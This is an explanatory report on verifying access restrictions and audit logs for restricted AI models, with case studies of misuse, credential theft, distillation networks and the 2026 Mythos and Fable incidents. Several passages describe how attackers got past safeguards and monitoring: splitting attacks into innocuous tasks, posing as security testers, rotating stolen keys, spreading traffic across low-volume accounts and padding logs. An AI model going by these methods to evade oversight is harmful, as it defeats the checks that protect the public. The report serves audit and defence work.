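When the server starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program it has already reviewed. The program creates a signing key inside the protected area, and the chip signs a statement that the key belongs to that program. A log entry signed with this key must have come from the reviewed program. If the program writes a numbered entry before it releases each answer, every answer from that machine has an entry, and a deleted entry leaves a gap in the numbers.

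The components are already on sale. By its own account, 0G (2026), a company that sells AI computing, runs models inside protected areas on Intel and Nvidia chips and signs every response. Its service runs openly published models such as GLM-5. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Apple, Google and Meta all run related systems in production. *OpenPcc* (2026) argues that other companies can't adopt Apple's and Google's systems because they depend on proprietary hardware and a closed ecosystem. It proposes an open design for standard hardware.

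These systems use attestation to protect customers' privacy, but a monitoring body would need it to prove that the program on the server logs every request. The body would have to read the program's code, because a hash identifies the code but doesn't show what it does. It would also have to repeat the review whenever the developer updated the program, which may be every few days. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists software updates among the unsolved difficulties of these designs.

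The auditor must still trust the chip maker. Attestation also covers only the machines that produce it, so use of a copy of the model on an ordinary server elsewhere in the company would not appear in the attested log.

### Reconciling the log with the machines

Unrecorded sessions still use computing power, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare the chips' work with the request log.

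Suppose the machines that serve a restricted model count 1 billion tokens in a month (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), but the log entries add up to 970 million, leaving 30 million unexplained. If a typical session uses 50,000 tokens, the gap equals 600 sessions out of about 20,000.

Some of the gap may have harmless causes, such as servers repeating failed requests, engineers running automatic tests, or a meter counting text that the log leaves out. Suppose the developer produces test records that account for 22 million tokens. The remaining 8 million are equivalent to 160 sessions, and the auditor should keep asking about them.

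The meter's accuracy limits what the comparison can detect. If the meter may be wrong by 5%, the true total could be anywhere from about 950 to 1,050 million tokens, so a gap of 30 million could be measurement error. Even with a far more accurate meter, the auditor would not notice one unrecorded session, which is 0.005% of the month's total. Reconciliation can therefore reveal a hidden service with many users, but not an employee who wrote one exploit in a single unrecorded session.

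The meter also has to be outside the developer's control. If the developer's software counts the tokens, whoever removes sessions from the log can reduce the count as well. If a cloud company serves the model, its usage records are better evidence. Electricity measurements would be more independent still, but converting them into an expected amount of AI work adds another source of error.

A developer could also fill the gap with invented sessions about harmless programming so that the totals match. To catch this, the auditor could pick logged sessions at random and run them again on a trusted machine. The same model with the same input and settings should give nearly the same answer. Small numerical differences between runs make an exact match difficult, so the auditor needs a rule for how much difference to accept.

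### Six layers for international agreements

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines a harder version of the same problem, which is how rival governments could check each other's compliance with AI rules even if one of them is determined to cheat. The RAND working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, distinguishes checking the uses of computing power that a country declares from checking that it has no undeclared ones. An access log is a kind of declaration, so the same distinction applies between checking the uses it records and checking that it omits none.

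One proposal has six largely independent layers of verification. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Make chips record traces of their own activity | Some versions are common, but serious technical and security problems remain |
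| Network taps | Copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs suitable devices; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Measure power use, for example, and compare it with the total declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Give staff a safe way to report violations | Ready to use, but effectiveness is unclear |
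| Interviews of staff | Look for inconsistencies between accounts | Has precedents, but depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Collect human, cyber and signals intelligence | Has precedents, but outsiders struggle to verify the findings |

Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the hardware layers until substantial further research is done. The scheme also covers only activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. A large developer's service may well be that big, but one misused account is far too small for the scheme to detect.

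The verification layers that rely on people look the most useful for access logs in the near term. An engineer who switches off logging on a server knows about it, and two or three colleagues may too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests requiring at least five employees in different divisions to sign declarations that no forbidden research is taking place. A monitoring body could ask for a similar declaration that no one uses a restricted model outside the log. This would make a conspiracy riskier, although the five signatories may not know about it. Some outsiders already have an opportunity to question employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that began assessing its safeguards and monitoring systems in November 2026, under protocols that include discussions with employees.

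### Grading the evidence

An audit usually combines records of very different quality. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading each record by the kind of tampering the auditor could detect.

| Grade | Evidence | Tampering that could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An AI agent's own account of what it did | Any |
| 1 | Unsigned logs controlled by the provider | Changes by the provider or whoever runs the servers |
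| 2 | Signed records in a Merkle tree whose roots outsiders have witnessed | False records that the provider created before sending the root |
| 3 | Records produced by attested software | A compromise of the hardware or its keys |

The evidence for a conclusion gets the grade of the weakest record it depends on. For example, an auditor might have request logs that are attested (grade 3), a list of approvals that was witnessed (grade 2), and, as the only record of staff access, a file that the developer can edit (grade 1). The conclusion that nobody outside the programme used the model depends on all three, so its evidence is grade 1. A narrower conclusion about approved customers could leave out the staff file and get grade 2.

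Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade the auditor's independence from the company, and whether any AI system used in the audit shares components with the system being audited. They give the whole audit the lowest of its three grades. They reason that anyone trying to cheat will target the weakest part, so an average would overstate the assurance the audit provides.

They calculate what these grades would mean for an AI agent that checks a company's purchases. In their model, an internal team using the provider's ordinary logs never discovers that an operator has rewritten them. An outside firm with a witnessed log discovers and reports the rewriting 90% of the time. They chose the probabilities themselves, so these figures illustrate the reasoning and aren't evidence from real audits.

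Under the minimum rule, an audit with one poor record gets the same grade as an audit with only poor records, so a developer has little reason to improve its logs one at a time. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that any sufficiently pessimistic rule would rarely overstate assurance, and that their result depends on treating a grade 2 for independence as comparable to a grade 2 for evidence. The separate grades are probably more useful to a monitoring body than the combined grade, because they show which part to fix.

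### When the developer keeps no text

All of these methods work better with detailed records, but many customers don't want the developer to have them. Banks, hospitals and law firms have duties of confidentiality, and some can't send client data to a company that will store it, so they need zero data retention.

Under zero data retention, the developer still needs account names, times and token counts to bill customers. These records are most of the evidence about who used the model, and a monitoring body can use them to match accounts to approvals, look for stolen logins and check the token total against the machines. It can't read a sample of conversations or compare the work with the customer's stated purpose, because most of the developer's evidence about what customers used the model for is gone.

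Developers have been reluctant to combine zero data retention with their least restricted models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, Help Net Security reported that permissive cyber models might come with limits on zero data retention, especially for customers who reach the model through another company's platform. OpenAI knows less directly about who those users are, what environment they work in and what they are using the model for, and the text of their exchanges with the model may be its only way to find out.

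As a compromise, the developer could discard the text but keep a hash of it, with a random string added before hashing so that nobody can guess short messages by trial and error. If the customer kept the text and the random string, an auditor could later check that the customer hadn't edited its copy. If the customer had deleted the text, the auditor could tell from the hash that an exchange took place but couldn't recover the text.

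### Automated monitoring of text that customers hold

Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5, partly because requests made with a stolen login often look normal individually. It expected customers to dislike the change. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes Anthropic's warning of "real risks to our business success," especially if competitors didn't follow. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention for its frontier models.

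Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a different arrangement on 1 September, and a public beta opened on 23 November. Metz reports that the text must still exist for 30 days, but that customers can now store it in their own cloud accounts. The arrangement works roughly like this:

1. The system writes requests and answers to the customer's storage, encrypted with keys that the customer controls, and deletes the temporary copies.
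2. Anthropic's monitoring software scans the stored text for patterns across conversations.
3. If it finds a possible problem, it creates a "Safety Case" with the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations, but no text from them.
4. The customer's security team investigates. According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, it then reports back to Anthropic, which receives information about the alert but can't open the conversations.

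As with OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, a monitoring body can count the cases and see how long they stayed open, but it needs the customer's cooperation to judge them. It may also need the cloud provider's cooperation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays in its environment.

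Alerting the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if a criminal has stolen one of its logins, and its staff can recognise unusual work better than Anthropic's can. But if the customer is the offender, the alert goes to the organisation under suspicion. A dishonest firm could claim the alert was a false alarm, or withdraw the encryption key and leave the auditor with unreadable files. A monitoring body would therefore want contracts that require customers to preserve both the text and the keys while an investigation is open.

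The auditor also needs to know what the monitoring covers. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that on Anthropic's own platform, the monitoring applies to requests through the main programming interface but doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch processing results or sessions with Anthropic's managed agents. The customer's own staff also can't directly read the stored safety records, which are in a protected format. An investigator would presumably have to use the conversation identifiers to look for the text in the customer's other systems, which may not have it.

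There may also be a gap in the records for autumn 2026. Anthropic promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready, and the public beta came almost twelve weeks after the announcement. An auditor investigating one of these customers may have only alerts and billing records for that period, unless the customer kept the conversations.

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who says that OpenAI's Private Safety Processing detects misuse but doesn't provide a forensic record, and that zero data retention shifts investigation to the customer.

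### Text that nobody at the developer can read

OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, which hides a customer's text from the company even while the model processes it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that a small group of customers began using it in November 2026 and that it runs on isolated, attested hardware.

If restricted models moved to such a system, any software that looked for misuse would also have to run inside the protected area. A monitoring body could review that software, use attestation to confirm that the servers run it, and send planted cases of misuse to test whether it raises alerts. It could also still compare token counts with the log. But if the software missed a new kind of attack, the developer could not reread the text to find out why, and the monitoring body would have to rely on the customer's copy.

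### Summaries that hide individual conversations

A developer can also give the auditor summaries instead of conversations. Software groups the conversations by topic, then describes each group and reports its size. It leaves out or merges small groups, because a description of three people's work might identify them.

Summaries are almost useless for finding rare misuse. If ten of the programme's 5,000 approved accounts are misused and the software reports only groups of at least 50 accounts, the ten can't form a group of their own. They will be included in a large group such as "exploit development," along with hundreds of honest testers.

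They are more useful for checking the programme as a whole. If 200 accounts are working on industrial control systems but only 40 applications mention them, either the applications are out of date or many customers are doing work they weren't approved for. The auditor can also check that the conversations in all the groups add up to the total in the witnessed log, so that the developer can't leave out an embarrassing group undetected. The developer could still describe a group misleadingly, and the auditor would have to read some of its conversations to check.

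## What log audits have found in practice

Most published findings from AI access logs come from the companies that keep them. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish threat reports describing accounts they have banned and what the account holders were doing. These reports show how people get hold of accounts they shouldn't have, and which records revealed it. But they are not audits of an access restriction, and almost none of the cases involve the restricted cyber models. Outside auditors have been checking access to other restricted resources, such as intelligence databases and patient records, for longer.

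### What the providers report

OpenAI began reporting in February 2024 and had disrupted and reported over 40 networks by the time it published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The most detailed recent account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic had earlier published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), about an operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, and *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), about large networks of fraudulent accounts.

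| Case | How Anthropic noticed it | How long it ran | Accounts | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage | Sustained activity triggered detection | No start date given | Not given | Very little |
| Attacks on European political groups | Not given | A month | Stolen keys, number not given | Published network addresses and domains |
| Russian propaganda on Central African radio | Tip from outside investigators | Not given | 1 | The investigators confirmed who was involved |
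| About 70 fake news sites | Existing investigation into the region | Not given | 1 | The sites themselves |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Internal investigation | Not given | 29 | Matching videos on social media |
| Covert AI platform for virologists | A classifier blocked a request | Not given | Not given | Very little |
| Copying of Claude by three Chinese developers | Patterns across many accounts | Not given | About 24,000 | Other companies confirmed parts |

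Anthropic rarely publishes the time between the first misuse and its discovery. This is a serious gap, because that delay is probably the best single measure of how well a company reads its own logs.

### How investigators noticed the misuse

Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually.

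Anthropic says the sustained attack eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests at several per second, faster than any person could work. This speed and volume revealed an attack that was not apparent from individual requests, so a more patient attacker would presumably have lasted longer. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

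A single blocked request can also start an investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier stopped someone from using Claude to write a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't offered. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a service with zero data retention to hide the content.

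Other cases began with tips from outside organizations rather than with the logs. Anthropic first learned of the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate Russian influence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits a lead from WhatsApp with helping it discover a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT. A monitoring body that relied only on the provider's alerts might have missed both operations.

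Some operators disclosed details of their work in their requests to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked it to polish their work reports, which revealed their security precautions. Operators did the same in October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) states that the Russian operators mainly used the model to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and that OpenAI mostly didn't see them use it to create campaign material. An auditor who searched only for propaganda would have missed most of what those accounts did.

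### Genuine credentials in the wrong hands

In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys. The activist's software searched public software packages for keys that developers had left in them by mistake. It then rotated among the keys, so that the attacks mixed with the legitimate owners' traffic. Anthropic counted 42 targets, and the activist broke into at least 14 of them.

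Anthropic also found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for extortion, had used one victim's key for about three weeks. In both cases, the access log would show a real customer with a valid key, so an auditor who only matched accounts to approvals would find nothing wrong.

Identity checks are less effective when criminals target the checks themselves. One Russian-speaking criminal sent victims to fake verification pages that passed their details to the real service. The victims completed genuine identity checks, and the criminal took over the verified sessions. The same person tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its API keys, then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to access an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt failed, but it published no evidence that would let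 outsiders confirm this.

Anthropic reported no malicious cyber activity on its restricted Fable and Mythos models. That could mean the restrictions worked, or that misuse resembled the approved testers' normal work too closely for anyone to recognise it. Fable 5 had also been on the market for at most three of the nine months the report covers, which gave attackers little time to misuse it and investigators little time to notice.

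### Networks of fraudulent accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this restriction. They were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 700 each.

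The developers bought access from resellers that run thousands of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic describes signs such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing among DeepSeek's accounts, and near-identical prompts aimed at the same narrow skills. On its own, such a prompt looked like a normal request for data analysis.

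Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is evidence that an organised group can adapt within a day, and an auditor who checked the logs only once a year would see the change long afterwards.

The copying continued after the February bans. Between May and July, Anthropic observed over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, another Chinese developer. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, or about 850 per account.

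Moonshot's activity was much harder to detect from any single account. In one ten-day period, it passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which wouldn't stand out among ordinary subscribers. An auditor who ranked accounts by volume would have a fair chance of finding Alibaba's accounts but almost no chance of finding Moonshot's. In February, Anthropic had linked an earlier campaign to Moonshot by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior employees. It noted that the variety of accounts made the campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

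These networks got around a location restriction on models that anyone elsewhere could sign up for. A group that wanted thousands of accounts in a programme such as Daybreak Red would need thousands of plausible companies, so it would more likely steal a few good credentials, as the activist and the ShinyHunters affiliates did.

Zhipu, another Chinese developer, did try to copy a restricted skill, Fable's cyber abilities, but eventually gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic then saw Zhipu's employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. So the restriction on Fable seems to have worked against Zhipu, but a log audit limited to Fable would have missed the switch to other models.

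### When the log couldn't settle the purpose

In some cases in the September report, investigators read the full text and still did not know whether the work was harmful. One scientist used Claude to build a catalogue of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also included toxins that cause paralysis. Another scientist redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

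Anthropic's classifier mostly let this work through, by design, because it targets known biological weapons that a novice might try to make. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. It banned their accounts for using Claude from places where it doesn't offer service, which it could do without determining what the toxins were for.

An operator's purpose can also be obvious from the rest of its business without showing in any conversation. A Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, the characters talked to at least 25,000 users. The instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and only the studio's other files and marketing showed the deception.

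Anthropic also conducted a review that was closer to an audit. It covered 30 days of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions, and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also serve a weapons programme. This is more informative than a list of bans, because the investigators started from a defined group of users instead of an alert, and reported the harmless work as well. Anthropic didn't say how many accounts were involved or how it had identified the group, so nobody else can repeat the review.

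### What outsiders can confirm

Outsiders can most easily check a provider's report of misuse when the misuse left traces outside the provider's own systems. Anyone can check that the fake news sites Anthropic lists share the same hosting. Anthropic also found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that exactly matched text written by Claude. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the banned accounts overlapped with groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had already described publicly, and someone had reportedly used the email address behind one ChatGPT account to send phishing messages.

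These traces confirm that an operation existed, but not how many accounts it used, when it started or what the model refused, because only the provider's log contains that information. For GTG-1002, Anthropic didn't publish technical indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other companies could have compared with their own records. It also withheld the names of the biology laboratories to protect scientists it hadn't accused of wrongdoing. That is a good reason, but it leaves readers with only the company's description.

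The accusations against the Chinese developers have somewhat better support. Industry partners confirmed some of the attributions Anthropic made in February. Just Security reported that OpenAI had separately told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees got around its access restrictions. The accused companies could offer contrary evidence, but none of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations.

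### What the reports leave out

Threat reports cover only misuse that someone detected. Anthropic acknowledges that the cases in its September report aren't typical, since it chose the most notable and novel ones. It also analysed a larger set of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators found them. That analysis can show how those users behaved, but not how many others Anthropic missed. If the number of banned accounts doubled the next year, readers couldn't tell whether misuse had grown or detection had improved.

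Users who were caught are probably also more careless than those who weren't. Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs but repeatedly told Claude which institution they worked for. Anthropic makes a related point about biology, saying that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated. These reports may therefore contain the least information about the most capable attackers.

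Each provider also sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work. The virologists' platform did this automatically, sending a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, the operator regained access within days.

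Outside tips could give a rough estimate of how many misused accounts a provider misses. Suppose journalists, victims and other companies report 20 misused accounts in a year, and the provider had already found 12 of them. Its detection rate for accounts of this kind would be about 60%, so if it found 300 in total, the real number would be about 500. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by checking how many animals in a second catch they had already marked in the first.

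The estimate assumes that outsiders and the provider find cases independently, and they often don't. A journalist can notice a fake news site but not a private request for an exploit, so the estimate would be far more reliable for propaganda than for cyber misuse. Even so, a monitoring body could reasonably require providers to record whether they already knew about each account named in a tip.

### Audits of FBI searches

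Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages with Americans. FBI staff may search the data for an American only if the search is reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Lawyers from the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence review the searches and report violations to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The FBI is part of the Justice Department, so the court is the more independent check.

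The reviewers found many violations by people who were entitled to log in. FBI staff had searched for protesters and political donors, among others, without adequate grounds, and the court criticised the violations as widespread. From 2021, the FBI changed its search system so that staff had to choose to include Section 702 data, which the system had previously included by default. They also had to write down a reason before reading the results of a search for an American, and get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches.

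Compliance improved after these changes, as the court acknowledged. It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the audits, because the FBI introduced new training and software at about the same time. But the audits showed which mistakes were common, and some of the fixes were simple. An AI developer could similarly leave the restricted version of a model off by default, as OpenAI already does, and ask users for a reason at the start of each session.

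### Audits of patient records

Hospitals have a similar problem with employees who look up the records of neighbours, colleagues or celebrities. The record system logs who opened which patient's file, and software can compare each entry with appointments, wards and work schedules. A nurse may have a good reason to open the file of a patient on another ward, but the log shows who opened it, so an auditor can ask that nurse why.

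A trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2022 tested whether email warnings deter hospital employees who have opened records without authorisation from doing it again. The hospital emailed some of the employees its monitoring had caught and left the others unwarned. Those who received a warning were far less likely to reoffend. The trial could count only the repeat offences that the monitoring detected, so an employee who found a less obvious way to snoop would be counted as having stopped.

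Like these employees, approved users of a restricted AI model have jobs and access to lose. A quick message asking about an unusual request might well stop a security tester curious about a system outside the contract. It would do little to stop a spy or a thief with a stolen key, and would mainly tell them that someone was watching.

The larger difference is how an auditor establishes the purpose of a search or request. An FBI search should relate to an investigation with its own file, and a hospital employee should have some connection to the patient. An auditor reading an AI model's log usually has no comparable record to check a request against. For security testing, a developer could create one by asking users to attach a contract reference to each project.

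## The Mythos Preview and Fable 5 cases of 2026

Two incidents in 2026 tested the access restrictions on Anthropic's strongest models. In April, members of an online forum reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Most of what outsiders know about the April case comes from one unnamed source. Few people outside the companies and the government seem to have read the report at issue in the June dispute.

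### Unapproved users of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing. The company withheld it from general release because the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser and write working exploits for them, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

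Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and on one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) quotes the full article as saying that this person also provided screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. The demonstration is fairly good evidence that somebody outside the programme could still use Mythos Preview when Bloomberg saw it. The start date is less certain, because readers can't inspect the documents.

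The forum's members collect information about unreleased AI models. *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of how they gained access to the model. They guessed its online location using details of Anthropic's other models from a data breach at Mercor, a company that makes AI training data. One member also had access to Anthropic's systems through contract work evaluating its models.

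The Next Web emphasises the guess, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group used the contractor's credentials. The group may well have needed both. If the guess alone was enough, a server was answering people without checking whether they had approval. If the group needed the contractor's login, login records might have revealed that the credential was being shared.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the problem further back, to a compromise of the open-source tool LiteLLM that attackers exploited to breach Mercor. A weakness in a supplier's software may therefore have helped unauthorized users find a restricted model at Anthropic. An audit of all the approved Glasswing organisations would not have covered Mercor or the contractor.

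The group reportedly used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. According to Hart, this was partly because its members just wanted to play with a new model and partly because they worried that cybersecurity requests would alert Anthropic. Bloomberg also reported that they had accessed other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic's published statements at the time confirmed neither detail.

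### What Anthropic said about its records

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a "third-party vendor environment", meaning systems that an outside contractor uses to work on Anthropic's models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company had detected no breach beyond the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems. In these statements, Anthropic did not say how many people gained access, when they started or what they asked the model to do.

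Anthropic was therefore investigating a failure of its own restriction. Press reports from that week mention no outside body that read the logs, and the investigation's results don't seem to have become public. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, might have been a natural choice to review the logs, but Hart noted that it apparently didn't yet have Mythos Preview.

If Bloomberg's source is right, claim 1, that only approved people reached the capability, was false on the programme's first day. The incident provides less evidence about claim 4, that the records are complete and true. Anthropic could have missed the sessions for several reasons:

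- Its logs recorded the sessions under the contractor's account, but nobody looked closely. More frequent checks could have caught them.
- Its logs recorded the sessions but didn't identify the person behind each one, perhaps because several contractors shared a key. Anthropic would then have needed the contractor's records too.
- The sessions never reached Anthropic's logs. Then no amount of reading would have helped.

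Techopedia's *Anthropic's Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* gives some support to the last possibility. People familiar with the matter told Techopedia the activity appeared to involve an external development platform, not Anthropic's production API, the interface that customers' software normally uses. An auditor who asked only for the production log might have received a complete, unaltered file with none of these sessions in it.

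The value of Anthropic's reassurance depends on the same unknown. Finding no evidence of spread gives a company some confidence that nobody went further only if it has detailed logs of the systems around the vendor's environment. Without those logs, it would find no evidence even if someone had.

The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Hart that Anthropic can "log and track model use" and that this kind of failure was "entirely imaginable". Hart concluded that the company wasn't monitoring closely enough. That seems fair, because the programme had only about 50 approved organisations and staff could have reviewed a large share of the accounts. But the sessions may have been hard to recognise as unauthorised. A contractor who evaluates models is supposed to give them miscellaneous small tasks, and the group's caution left the cyber classifiers little to flag. If the group used the evaluator's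 account, the best clue would probably have been login records showing several people or devices using it.

Daring Fireball asks why anyone should assume that Chinese or Russian intelligence agencies didn't also gain access to the model, if a group of enthusiasts could. The incident isn't evidence that they did, but to rule it out, Anthropic would need good records of every route to the model, and outsiders would need some way to check those records.

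US congressman Greg Casar raised a similar problem later in the year, in a letter about separate incidents involving Anthropic's models in misconfigured cyber tests. He asked the company what it still didn't know about each incident and when its internal rules required it to inform the affected parties and the government.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June case began with Fable 5, the public version of a model. According to Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after the launch, the US government acted on a narrower finding.

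| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the export controls |
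| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as an export control directive that cited "national security authorities", but names no statute. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export control powers of this kind.

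Export controls limit who may receive a technology. This order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order didn't require a general shutdown. Anthropic shut down both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

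### A rule that nobody could check for each user

Signing in and paying for an ordinary subscription doesn't establish a user's citizenship. A network address gives a rough location, but it wouldn't have shown the citizenship of a French engineer working in Texas or an American in Paris. When a business customer's employees shared one API key, Anthropic couldn't even tell them apart in its logs.

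The order gave Anthropic no time to check millions of users' passports. Even the few partner organisations that Anthropic had already approved for Mythos 5 presumably employed some foreign nationals. If Anthropic had kept either model online for Americans, it would have broken the order each time it mistook a foreign national for an American.

A complete shutdown is also much easier to verify. An auditor only has to confirm that no request reached either model after the cutoff. The auditor would need to know the nationality of the person behind each request to check the order as the government wrote it, and ordinary access logs don't include that.

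On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a set of US organisations. This approval was far easier to enforce than a rule about each person, because a developer can check an organisation's registration once and attach the result to its account. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether those organisations' foreign employees could use the model.

The nationality rule also didn't match the reported danger well. A way past Fable 5's safeguards works equally well for an American criminal, who would have kept access under the order. Mythos 5 was a strange target too, since Anthropic had already lifted its cyber safeguards for approved partners. The rule makes more sense as a result of the legal tool available. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* reports that officials saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse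 while Anthropic dealt with the problem.

### The evidence from Amazon

Researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic and the government agree on these facts but disagreed about whether they justified withdrawing the model.

On the day of the order, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order, and found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything new. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

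Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic named, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the one exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed nothing unique to its strongest models.

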